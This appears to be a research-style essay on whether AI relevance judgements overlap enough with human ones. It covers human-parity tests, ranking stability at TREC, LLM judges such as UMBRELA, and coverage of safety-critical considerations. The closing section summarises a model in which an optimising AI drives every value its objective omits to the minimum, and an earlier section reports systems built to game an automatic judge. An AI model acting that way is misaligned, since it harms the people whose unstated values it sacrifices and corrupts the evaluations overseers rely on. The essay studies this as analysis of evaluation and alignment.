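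The same emphasis can appear in models from many companies. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models about 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with answer limits as low as 50 words. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemma 4, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All eight gave more weight to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, so a developer who checked one of them against the other seven would probably not notice the lean. The study compared the models' answers with a list that had roughly equal numbers of arguments on each side, so it doesn't show whether people writing 50-word answers would have leaned the same way.

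However, models could agree with one another more than with people simply because people are less consistent. Suppose that models judge relevance correctly 95 per cent of the time and people 80 per cent, and that all their mistakes are independent. Then

- two models agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of items
- a model and a person agree on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77 per cent
- two people agree on 0.80² + 0.20² = 68 per cent

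Here the models agree with each other most, but they don't share a separate standard of relevance. If their standards really differed from people's, people would agree with one another more than with the models. This was almost always true in the essay study but not on the web pages, where GPT-5.4 predicted the crowd's judgements as well as a single reader could. A study that reports how much models agree with each other and with people can't show whether their standards differ unless it also reports how much people agree with one another.

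Combining many models' judgements may make a shared mistake harder to find. If five models all make the same mistake and one person notices it, Dawid and Skene's method, for instance, would give the models more weight than the person. Mohtadi and Demartini found that disagreement between models and people was concentrated in certain kinds of search, most often requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguous queries. A developer with few human assessors could use their time better by having them judge those kinds of queries, including the ones on which every model agrees.

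## Enough overlap defined as matching a human annotator

GPT-5.4 predicted which sentences a crowd of readers would highlight about as well as a single reader could. That would be enough overlap under one standard, often called human parity, which requires an AI system to agree with people at least as much as people agree with each other.

The main attraction of requiring a system to match a human annotator is that nobody has to choose a number. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that there is no established way to decide whether an F1 score of 0.6 is sufficient. Under this standard, the required score depends on how much people agree on the task. An F1 of 0.6 would be a little low for ERASER's film reviews, where two people probably reached about 0.69. On the human-rights cases, a kappa of only 0.24 would match a second specialist.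 The standard also seems fair, since no system can fully agree with both Ann and Ben when they disagree with each other.

The statistical tests for human parity come from research on whether a model can replace annotators, and they were not designed to show that a system is safe.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers have often assumed that a system can't agree with people better than people agree with each other. Simple arithmetic shows that it can. Suppose every line on a menu either matters to Mary or doesn't, and each annotator independently gets 20 per cent of the lines wrong. Then

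- two annotators agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of lines
- a perfect system agrees with each annotator on 80 per cent

The perfect system does better because only one side of each comparison makes mistakes. More generally, a system that is right with probability *a*, and whose mistakes are independent of the annotators', agrees with each of them at a rate of

- 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

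A system that only just matches a human annotator, at 68 per cent agreement, therefore still gets one line in five wrong.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same thing with simulated annotators who gave noisy yes-or-no answers. The annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of only 0.16, but a model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35, because training had averaged out much of their noise. The model could still agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other if they used information that it lacked, as a system would if only the hosts knew about Mary's allergy.

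The mistaken belief that human agreement sets a ceiling for models has caused practical problems. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected a new dataset of word similarities because models had reached human agreement on the old ones. An earlier review had found 20 real systems that agreed with annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other.

With real data, researchers usually don't know the correct answers, so they can't calculate *a*. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy against the true answer from its agreement with human labels, and notes that researchers have confused the two in many benchmarks. They can differ when annotators share a mistake. If every annotator thinks the vegetable soup contains no chicken, a system that notices the chicken stock will agree with them less than one that misses it.

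### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues devised a yes-or-no test for parity. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and a model each label the same 100 menu lines as relevant or irrelevant.

1. Leave Ann out. For each line, score the model by the share of the remaining annotators whose label it matches, and score Ann in the same way.
2. Calculate the share of lines on which the model scores at least as high as Ann, and the share on which Ann scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
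3. Subtract a margin from Ann's share, because a model is cheaper than a person. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ann's reduced share.
5. Repeat the comparison for Ben and Cara, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

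The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose the model scores higher than Ann on 12 lines, lower on 18, and ties with her on the other 70. The model's share is 0.82 and Ann's is 0.88. The model wins with a margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.006) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.23). The same labels therefore count as a win for the model if Ann is an expert, even though she did slightly better, but not if she is a crowd worker.

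Allowing a larger margin for experts makes sense for a research budget, because experts are expensive, but is harder to justify for safety, since people tend to consult experts when mistakes would be serious. Calderon and colleagues do allow researchers to consider how serious mistakes would be when setting the margin, and to require a model to beat more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high.

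They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. But the results depended heavily on the margin, which the team varied for four of the models. With a margin below 0.05, none of the four passed on any dataset except one. With a margin above 0.3, almost all of them passed on almost every dataset.

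Passing on one question is also weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Most of the models passed when they rated the relevance and coherence of summaries, but not their fluency or factual consistency. They all passed on questions about colour in pictures of skin lesions, but struggled with questions about shape.

Developers can also make parity look easier than it is by trying many models and prompts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of students' answers, trying about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42 per cent of all combinations passed. A suitable combination therefore often exists, but a developer who chose one arbitrarily could expect a pass rate closer to 42 per cent.

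Uneven labels are a more serious problem for relevance. When experts rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89 per cent of the time. Mistral, one of the weakest models overall, passed on that question because it also gave the top score most of the time. A long menu could cause a similar problem. Suppose only five of the 100 lines matter to Mary, all three annotators mark exactly those five, and a model marks nothing. The model ties with each annotator on 95 lines and loses on five, so its share is 0.95 and theirs is 1. The gap of 0.05 is small enough for the model to beat all three annotators, even with the margin for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to rare labels, and anyone using the test for relevance would need to do this.

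The team also proved that, by its test, the ideal model for yes-or-no questions always gives the annotators' majority answer. A model that found the chicken stock when most annotators had missed it would therefore do worse than one that missed it too.

### What AltRA-Test changes

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Instead of comparing the model with one person at a time, they measure what happens to agreement when the model takes a person's place:

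1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels and for the mixed ones.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in about 95 per cent of the samples or more, alpha for the mixed labels + 0.1 × (1 − alpha for the human labels) is greater than alpha for the human labels.

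The margin now depends on how much people disagree rather than on the type of annotator. The model may lower alpha by at most 0.01 if human alpha is 0.90, but by up to 0.06 if it is 0.40. The test is therefore strictest when people agree most, and it becomes too lenient when they barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

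They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The result depended mainly on the dataset. For example, every model they tried on the sentiment of restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct answers, so the team could check whether the models that passed the test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test on questions that have one correct answer and people usually get right (their average accuracy was 94 per cent). It is weaker evidence for relevance judgements, where people agree less and there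 may be several defensible answers.

### Comparing like with like

A model can appear to match a human annotator when researchers compare it with the majority vote of several people but compare those people with each other. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, three people and the model o3 judged whether captions returned by a search matched a picture. The model's kappa with the people's majority vote was 0.65, within the range of the people's kappas with each other (0.64 to 0.68). Its kappas with each individual person were lower, at 0.57 to 0.61.

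A majority vote is easier to agree with than a single annotator because it cancels out some individual mistakes. If three annotators each get 20 per cent of lines wrong independently, their majority is wrong on only 10.4 per cent. A system as accurate as one annotator, with its own independent mistakes, would agree with that majority on 74 per cent of lines, while two annotators would agree with each other on 68 per cent. The system would therefore seem six points better than a person, although it is only as accurate as one.

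Even with a like-for-like comparison, whether o3 matches a human annotator could depend on the test. By rough estimates, o3 would probably pass the Alternative Annotator Test and fail AltRA-Test. The average kappa between o3 and a person was about 0.07 lower than the average between two people, which corresponds to roughly 3.5 percentage points of raw agreement. That gap is well within even the smallest recommended margin of the Alternative Annotator Test. In AltRA-Test, replacing one of three labels affects two of the three pairs, so alpha would fall by about two-thirds of 0.07, or nearly 0.05, when the permitted fall would be only about 0.03.

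### Pooled labels and disputed items

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found the same mismatch in research on software. Studies in that field usually combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and score the model against it. The team instead calculated a matched human baseline by comparing each person's ratings with the median of everyone else's.

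The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of their results. The ratings concern how well a message explains the reason for a code change, how readable code is, and how adequately a summary describes code.

| Ratings | Model | Model with pooled label | People with one another | Person with the rest (matched baseline) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for changes, all messages | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
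| Reasons for changes, most disputed half | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Content of summaries (Java code) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

In the first three rows, the model appears to beat people if the benchmark is their agreement with one another. With the matched baseline, it falls behind in two of them, and its remaining lead on the disputed messages is not statistically significant. (Nor is Mistral Large's shortfall on readability.)

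An overall score also mixes clear cases with disputed ones, which can make a model's shortfall on the clear cases look smaller, although those are where a different answer is hardest to defend. On Java summaries that all three raters had scored the same, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, compared with a human baseline that is 1 by definition. On summaries that all three had scored differently, the model's agreement was 0.45 and the human baseline was only 0.02.

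The model's lead on disputed cases also doesn't show that it judged them better. On the menu lines where Ann and Ben disagree, their agreement with each other is zero. Anyone else, even someone flipping a coin, must side with one of them on every line, so agreement with the two averages one half. He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a person in the model's place and counting a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. The person's lead was 0.39 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

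Disputed cases make it hard to tell good judges from bad ones even without this selection effect. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted chest X-rays by how far five radiologists had agreed about them, then compared AI models with three other radiologists. When the task was to detect medical devices and the five were almost unanimous, the other radiologists had an F1 of 0.98, more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When the five had split three to two, the other radiologists' F1 dropped to 0.72, while the models averaged 0.76.

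When radiologists split three to two on a case, even an expert can't match the majority answer much more often than chance would. If 60 per cent of radiologists would give that answer, another radiologist will match it about 60 per cent of the time, and a coin flip will match it 50 per cent. A developer who tested a weak model mostly on such cases could conclude that it was as good as an expert.

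He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the software ratings. Over all items, each of the three scored significantly below the matched human baseline in all nine comparisons. Two systems that combined several judgements from a smaller model reached the baseline for readability, but not on every measure. These results show how a model can look as good as people without being so. They don't show that current models fall short of parity on relevance, because rating software is a different task and stronger models have come out since.

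### Whether people are a good enough standard

Even when a model passes a fair test, the result is only as good as the annotators it matched. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a model look good. This could also happen by accident. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers agreed with each other hardly more often than chance would predict. Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible and reporting how well the annotators agreed, so that readers can judge the result.

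Experts can share blind spots too, as the radiologists who missed the breast mass did. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes a model shares with the annotators.

Whether a model passes can also depend on which demographic group the annotators come from. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the annotators. When they required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx annotators.

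It also matters why the annotators disagree. If most of their disagreement is error, a model at parity can make about as many errors as they do, and the agreement required for parity would rise if they corrected their work. In the VariErr study, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when annotators withdrew the explanations they no longer accepted. A model that agreed with them at 0.40 would have been above parity before the corrections and below it afterwards, even though its answers stayed the same.

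If most of the disagreement is legitimate, a model can fail for having a reasonable minority view. If most annotators reject Ann's view that guests with allergies should hear about every risk, both Ann and a model that shared her view would probably fail the test. Omar and colleagues intend their main test for judgements that annotators share, and suggest a stricter version for studies of differing perspectives. In that version, a model also fails if it makes the labels noticeably more uniform than people's.

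### Copies of one model repeat the same mistake

Both tests put a single model label alongside human ones. A developer whose model passes will often go further and replace all the people with models, which can share mistakes. Copies of one model are the extreme case, because a second copy that always gives the same answer can't catch anything the first one missed.

If 1,000 guests had Mary's allergy, and each had a different host with a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the stock, about 200 would get no warning. The other 800 would, and word might spread. If every host instead relied on the same model, with the same 20 per cent chance of overlooking it, either all the guests would get a warning or none would. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases, and the model would agree with a typical host as often as another host would. But with the model, there is a one-in-five chance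 that nobody notices the problem, which is especially dangerous when the missing item is rare and critical.

Rewording the question may not help much, since *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that the same model gave highly consistent answers to different prompts. Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a group of models is worth:

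- effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. For identical copies, *φ* is 1, so any number of them counts as one judge. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 count as 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The reference answers may have been wrong for some of those items, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they were.

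People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, as the physics undergraduates' shared misconception showed. So the objection depends on whether copies of a model repeat each other's mistakes more than different people do. A developer could test this by having several people and several runs of the model judge the same items, and counting how often everyone in each group misses the same thing. Neither the Alternative Annotator Test nor AltRA-Test makes this comparison, so a model could pass both and still repeat one mistake for every user.

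## Enough overlap defined as reaching the same decision

Parity with human annotators depends on every mark, including those that don't affect anyone's decision. Suppose Mary's host wants to know whether a set menu is suitable for her. Ann marks the roast chicken and Ben marks the soup made with chicken stock. Their marks don't overlap, but either mark would lead him to book another restaurant, so the difference doesn't matter to him.

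This suggests another definition of enough overlap, in which people and an AI system can differ about what is relevant as long as the resulting decision stays the same. The definition is appealing because people usually judge relevance to decide something. The best evidence on it comes from document search, where researchers have long needed to know whether the search engine that won an evaluation would still have won if someone else had judged the documents.

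### How relevance judgements rank search systems

Many of these evaluations take place at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. A typical one works like this:

1. Assessors write a set of search topics, often about 50.
2. Every competing system searches the same collection and returns a ranked list of documents for each topic.
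3. The organisers pool the documents near the top of those lists. One assessor per topic judges the pool, and documents outside it count as irrelevant.
4. The organisers score each system on each topic, usually giving more credit for relevant documents near the top of its list. They average the scores over all topics and rank the systems.

Another assessor would produce different judgements, and possibly a different ranking.

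Researchers compare two rankings with Kendall's tau. A pair of systems is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. For *n* systems, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* gives the formula as

- tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly opposite ones a tau of −1. Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If two rankings order 19 of those pairs differently, tau is (171 − 19) / 190 = 0.80. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered differently is (1 − tau) / 2, which is 10 per cent here and 5 per cent when tau is 0.90.

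### Voorhees's study

The classic test is Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. For 48 topics from TREC-4, NIST had three independent sets of judgements, one from the original assessor and two from other assessors. Voorhees repeatedly chose one of the three sets at random for each topic and ranked the systems using each resulting combination.

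The assessors often disagreed. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012) gives the overlap in her study as 0.301 to 0.494. Overlap here is the number of documents that all the assessors being compared judged relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The lowest figure is for all three assessors together. The systems' scores changed with the assessors, but their ranking hardly did. The mean tau between rankings was 0.938, according to NIST, so only about 3 per cent of pairs of systems swapped places. Results were similar with other topics, scoring measures and kinds of assessor.

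A strict assessor lowers every system's score and a lenient one raises it, so scores can change without changing the ranking. Disagreement between assessors changes the ranking only if it helps some systems more than others.

The result has mostly held up on newer material. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had eight search researchers rejudge passages for 43 web queries from 2019, which came without a description of what the searcher wanted. Kappa between the old and new judgements was only about 0.3, even when the team merged the four grades of relevance into two, but tau was 0.88 to 0.90.

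Figures like these have become a standard. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, suggest a tau of 0.9 as the minimum for replacing human judgements with a model's, because two sets of human judgements for TREC-6 produced a tau of 0.896. This threshold applies the human parity standard to rankings instead of marks. It does not account for how much harm choosing the wrong system would do.

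### A second assessor in three languages

Rankings were less stable in NeuCLIR, a TREC 2022 track that used English queries to search news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports that a second assessor rejudged some topics in each language. The table gives tau across five scoring measures. The overlap figures were calculated from the published label counts.

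| Language | Topics rejudged | Overlap | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 12 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.78 |
| Persian | 8 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.51–0.65 |

None of the 15 tau values reached 0.9. For Persian, the official assessors accepted 90 documents and the second assessor accepted 47, with only 11 in common. The two rankings agreed on surprisingly many pairs given so little overlap, but between 17 and 25 per cent of pairs still swapped places. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the order "may not change much" with a different assessor, but this understates the change for Persian.

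Overlap doesn't predict stability well either. The Russian assessors overlapped almost as much as the Chinese ones, but their rankings agreed less on every measure. The team warns that with so few topics, chance can affect the results a lot, and this may be the main reason the taus are lower than Voorhees's.

### Close decisions

Researchers have also used the same-decision definition to argue for AI judges. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether judgements from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages, lead to the same conclusions about search systems as judgements from NIST's assessors. Tau between the two resulting rankings of the 75 systems at a 2024 TREC track was 0.89, and the study concluded that the tool could replace fully manual judgements.

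Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that a high tau can come from easy comparisons. Almost any judge can tell a very bad system from a good one, and each such pair counts as an agreement. When they included only the 20 systems that human assessors ranked highest, tau fell to 0.51, so the tool and the assessors disagreed about the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs. The assessors ranked the tool's top system fifth, and the tool ranked the assessors' top system sixth.

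Some of this drop would occur with any judge, because small differences in score are easy to reverse. The assessors had judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance could explain some of the discrepancies. They also don't report how well two groups of people would agree about the top 20, so we can't conclude from the 0.51 that the tool is worse than a second group of assessors would be. But it does show that a tau of 0.89 is a poor guide to the hard decisions, which are usually between good search engines because the person choosing has already ruled out the bad ones.

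### Legal experts and model judges

In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with individual experts. The experts were four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts who had helped curate the court's collection of rules. They graded 812 pairs, each made up of a query and a document from that collection, as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant.

The experts who judged a pair all gave it the same grade in 54 per cent of cases, mostly because they agreed that the document was irrelevant. In 18 per cent, at least one expert called the document relevant and another called it irrelevant. One query was just "rules of procedure". The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both sets. One expert could reasonably accept all these documents, another could count the amendments as only partially relevant, and a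 third could reject everything about the institute.

The team then had three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4) grade the same pairs. With two prompts each, this made six model judges. The researchers ranked 15 search systems by each judge's grades and compared the result with the ranking from the experts' average grades. They used four scoring measures:

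- precision at 10: the share of the first ten results that are relevant
- recall at 10: the share of all known relevant documents that appear in the first ten
- nDCG at 10: a score that gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for placing them near the top
- reciprocal rank: 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result

| Measure | Tau, model judges | Model judges at 0.9 or above | Tau, single experts |
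| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79–0.87 | 0 of 6 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77–0.85 | 0 of 6 | 0.16–0.92 |
| nDCG at 10 | 0.81–0.92 | 4 of 6 | 0.54–0.94 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.83–0.94 | 4 of 6 | 0.77–0.92 |

Fernandes and colleagues follow Voorhees in treating rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. The six model judges met this standard in 8 of 24 comparisons, and never on precision or recall. In three of those eight, the margin of error extended below 0.9. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports taus of 0.92 for nDCG and 0.90 for reciprocal rank for a newer AI judge on the same collection. Both meet the standard, but the newer judge did no better than the best of the six.

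Single experts did no better than the models, reaching 0.9 in 5 of 16 comparisons, even though each expert's own grades were part of the average. The system with the best recall dropped to twelfth place when ranked by one expert's judgements. That expert had left 99 pairs ungraded, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the four experts ranked the same systems so differently that anyone who defines enough overlap as reaching "the same decision" also needs to say whose decision they mean.

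The models that graded documents most like the experts sometimes ranked systems less like the experts than other models did. With the simpler prompt, DeepSeek's grades were closer to the experts' average than GPT-5 mini's (a mean error of 0.46 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 2), but its ranking of systems by nDCG agreed less with the experts' ranking (a tau of 0.81 against 0.92). GPT-5 mini graded too generously, which affects a ranking less if it raises all systems' scores about equally. This supports part of the same-decision definition, because an AI system can differ from people quite often without changing the result.

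### What averaging hides

Rankings of search systems are stable largely because each one is an average over many topics. Suppose one assessor's judgements put engine A ahead of engine B by 0.05 on every topic. A different assessor would shift the gap on each topic by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Over *n* topics, the average shift has a standard deviation of 0.20 / √*n*. If the shifts follow a normal distribution and are independent of one another, the new assessor would put B ahead with a probability of

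- 40 per cent with 1 topic
- 11 per cent with 25 topics
- 4 per cent with 50 topics

These numbers are invented, but practice in the field follows the same logic. *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) supports the rule of thumb that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. *The Effect Of Topic Set Size On Retrieval Experiment Error* (Voorhees and Buckley, 2002) points out that how two systems compare varies a great deal from topic to topic.

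Agreement between people also varies by topic. In an exercise at a university in Madrid, Urbano and colleagues had two people judge about 100 web pages for each of 17 topics. Overlap averaged 0.42, but ranged from 0.11 to 0.76. On the topic with the lowest overlap, one judge accepted nine times as many pages as the other. That disagreement hardly affects an average over all the topics, but it could decide the outcome for someone who only cares about that topic.

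Mary's dinner is a single decision, so there is nothing to average. Even over many dinners, the mistakes wouldn't cancel. A search engine can make up for bad results on one topic with good results on another, but an assistant that fails to warn one guest about the chicken stock can't make up for it by giving another guest an unnecessary warning.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that is the same on every topic. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite research showing that many language models tend to call a passage relevant if it contains the query's words. A model with this bias would favour search engines that match words, and adding more topics would make the wrong result look more certain.

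### Right answers for different reasons

Suppose an AI assistant advises Mary not to order the soup because it is salty, and her host gives the same advice because it contains chicken stock. They would reach the same decision every time the restaurant served that soup. If the cook then used less salt but kept the stock, the assistant would recommend the soup and the host would still advise against it. A developer who had compared only their decisions would have had no warning of this disagreement.

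Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes a similar result from an experiment that ranked search systems after choosing the "relevant" documents at random. This favoured documents that many systems had retrieved. Popularity is a rough guide to relevance. At TREC-8, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. But the best systems find relevant documents that the others miss, so this method made them look as bad as the worst systems, which find irrelevant documents that no others retrieve.

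Agreement can also break down because people respond to the test. Clarke and Dietz describe a system that a team at the University of Waterloo built to exploit automatic judging, by using a language model's relevance judgements to order its results. It came fifth by UMBRELA's judgements and 28th by people's. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results with UMBRELA's own grades. Tau between the tool's ranking and the human one fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and −0.40 for the top five, where the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. The tool gave twelve systems scores above 0.95, whereas human judgements put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. (Five systems and 27 queries are too few for the negative figure to mean much, but the inflated scores are hard to dismiss.)

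The reordering did improve the systems according to human judges, so UMBRELA's judgements contained some real information about relevance. But they were no longer useful for comparing systems that had all used them to order their results. Overfitting to human judgements may cause a similar problem. Parry and colleagues found that some systems based on language models ranked lower when new people judged the passages, and suggest that these systems may have adapted to how the original assessors interpreted the queries.

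A developer can look for bad reasons by changing one fact at a time, though this checks only the facts that somebody thinks to change. If the cook replaces the chicken stock with vegetable stock and the assistant still advises Mary against the soup, the chicken stock wasn't its only reason. If the cook keeps the chicken stock but leaves out the salt, the advice should stay the same.

### The same facts and different decisions

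People can also agree about which facts matter and still decide differently. For example, Ann and Ben could both mark the note about the soup pan, but only Ann would warn Mary about so small a risk. The two human-rights lawyers thought something similar might have happened in their cases.

In a search study by Parry and colleagues, two annotators judged passages for the query "is cdg airport in main paris". Both thought the searcher wanted to know how far the airport was from the city, and they agreed on what a perfect answer would contain. But one accepted passages that said only that the airport was near Paris, while the other rejected most passages that gave no travel details. Their agreement on this query was barely better than chance.

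A different decision is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has overlooked something. If the assistant doesn't warn Mary about the pan, it may have missed the note, or read it and weighed the risk as Ben did. Training it to notice more facts would help only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs to know which facts the system considered as well as what it decided.

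### When the same decision is enough

This definition is reasonable for choices that combine many small judgements, such as choosing a search engine, because mistakes in one direction can offset mistakes in the other. The people affected also need to agree on the right decision, or at least on who should make it, and the measure of success has to reflect what they care about. A model judge that ranks search engines well by the position of the first good result may be no use to a lawyer who needs to find every relevant document.

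The tests should include plenty of close decisions, and a developer should repeat the tests when circumstances change or when people start designing systems to pass them. Where the system might be right for the wrong reasons, the developer should also change individual facts in the test cases and check that the system's decisions change as they should.

An assistant that picks restaurants for an office's weekly lunches could meet these conditions. If it misjudges a restaurant, the staff have a dull lunch and choose somewhere else next time. But if no one at the office has allergies, hundreds of good choices there would be almost no evidence of whether the assistant would notice the stock in Mary's soup.

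## Enough overlap defined as covering what is critical to safety

The remaining definition of enough overlap concerns safety-critical considerations, those whose omission could lead to serious harm, like the chicken stock in Mary's soup. A system must take all of them into account, or miss one no more often than a stated rate. Its average overlap with people doesn't affect the result, so it may disagree with them about most of the menu as long as it takes the chicken stock into account.

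The score that matters is coverage, here the share of a list of critical considerations that the system takes into account. (Experts wrote comparable lists for MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning.)

### Ten considerations in a prescribing decision

Suppose ten considerations bear on a doctor's choice of antibiotic for a patient with a chest infection. One is the patient's severe allergy to penicillin. The others include the price, the number of doses a day and whether the patient prefers tablets or liquid. Assume that overlooking any of these nine would do no serious harm. System A identifies all nine but misses the allergy. System B identifies only six considerations, including the allergy. Neither system adds anything irrelevant.

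Plain recall counts each consideration once. Weighted recall gives some of them more weight:

- weighted recall = total weight of the considerations identified / total weight of all the considerations

| Measure | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain recall | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Weighted recall, allergy counts 3 times | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Weighted recall, allergy counts 10 times | 9/19 = 0.47 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
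| Pass-fail rule: must identify the allergy | Fail | Pass |

System B scores higher than System A once the allergy counts more than four times as much as any other consideration. But whatever weight the developer chooses, catching enough minor considerations can make up for missing the allergy. If the allergy counts ten times as much as each of 200 minor considerations, a system that catches everything except the allergy scores 200/210, or 0.95.

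A pass-fail rule prevents this, but it is crude. A system that misses one of five critical considerations gets the same result as a system that misses all five. System B passes even though it overlooked four things a good doctor would have thought about. A developer could therefore use the rule to exclude unsafe systems, then use average overlap to choose among the rest.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) applies weighted recall to the software that detects objects around self-driving cars. It scores each object from 0 to 1 based on how close it is, how near its path would bring it to the car, and how soon. In one scene, a detector missed a nearby vehicle that scored 0.98 and several distant ones that were heading elsewhere and scored 0. A standard measure counts all of these misses equally.

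The team ranked nine detectors under 1,500 settings for what counts as near or soon. The ranking differed from the standard one under 567 of the settings when a detection had to be within half a metre of the object's true position, and under 1,425 when it could be up to four metres away. However, many of the detectors that swapped places were almost tied. In one comparison, the detector that led by 0.722 to 0.717 on the standard measure trailed by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the safety-oriented one. The choice of settings can therefore change which detector ranks first, but the results don't show that any of the leading detectors was much safer than the others.

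### What an optimiser does to values its objective omits

A system that acts on an incomplete list may do more than overlook what is missing from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot an objective that omits some of what the person values. They assume that:

- the person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better
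- resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another
- each attribute has a lowest possible value
- the robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and more of each of these raises its score
- the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as the limits allow, or keeps rising forever if there is no maximum

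If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum in that state, even though the objective doesn't directly reward lowering them. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. That would increase its score, so the state couldn't have been the best one.

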